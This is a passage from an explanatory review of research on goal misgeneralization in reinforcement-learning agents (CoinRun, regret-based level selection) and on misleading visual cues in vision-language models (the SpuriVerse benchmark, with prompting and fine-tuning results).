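The 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold, because rare conflicting levels can fail to correct an agent. Suppose the reward on each level is between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels separate the two goals. An agent that follows the cue loses reward only on those levels, so its average loss is at most α. When α is 1%, a training method that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average may never correct the agent. The same agent could lose much more reward in use, where most levels may separate the goals.

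Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to keep agents from learning the wrong goal by selecting training levels according to regret, which is the best reward available on a level minus the reward the agent gets. An agent following the wrong goal has high regret on levels where the right goal requires different behavior, so it practices on those levels more often. They proved that an agent trained to within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average reward on any mix of the training levels.

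Every version of this method learned the intended goal in Cheese in the Corner when the goals differed in 1% of levels. The strongest version, which could edit levels and knew the highest possible reward for each, worked in all three games even when the goals differed in only 0.001% of levels. When the level-editing version had to estimate the highest reward from the agent's own past results, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. If the agent rarely finds the chests, that estimate is too low, and so is the estimate of the agent's regret.

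Selecting levels this way requires less knowledge than many repairs for image classifiers, because nobody has to identify the cue in advance. But it requires levels that separate the goals, or a way to create them, and a correct reward on those levels. The equivalent for colored digits would be a supply of miscolored digits with correct labels.

### Cues that nobody planted

SpuriVerse, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, collects questions that models handling images and text already get wrong because of misleading cues. About 70% of its 124 cases involve either an object that usually appears with something else or an eye-catching object that draws attention away from the right answer. In one example, a model answers that a person walking with ski poles is skiing.

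Yang and colleagues tested whether a general warning could help when the cue differs from question to question. The prompt asked the model to describe any features that might mislead it and then answer without relying on them. On the generated images containing a cue, the warning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 42.9% to 58.1% and that of two smaller models by 15 and 23 points, but the models still got more than 40% of these images wrong. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by less than 2 points.

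Fine-tuning helped more. The researchers split the benchmark by type of cue, so the test set contained only cues absent from the training set. The table shows accuracy on the original misleading images and on ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-11B, misleading | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, misleading | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
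| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original misleading images | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated misleading images | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated misleading images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on generated images roughly doubled accuracy on unfamiliar cues but lowered each model's accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to attend more to the whole scene, and that some of their accuracy normally comes from shortcuts.

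The models may instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer, since it was wrong in the misleading training images. This would also explain why they got worse at ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is often right. The program that did well on VQA-CP by favoring answers that were rare in training used a similar strategy. Testing the fine-tuned models on the matching images without the cue would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that had only learned to avoid obvious answers should do badly on them.
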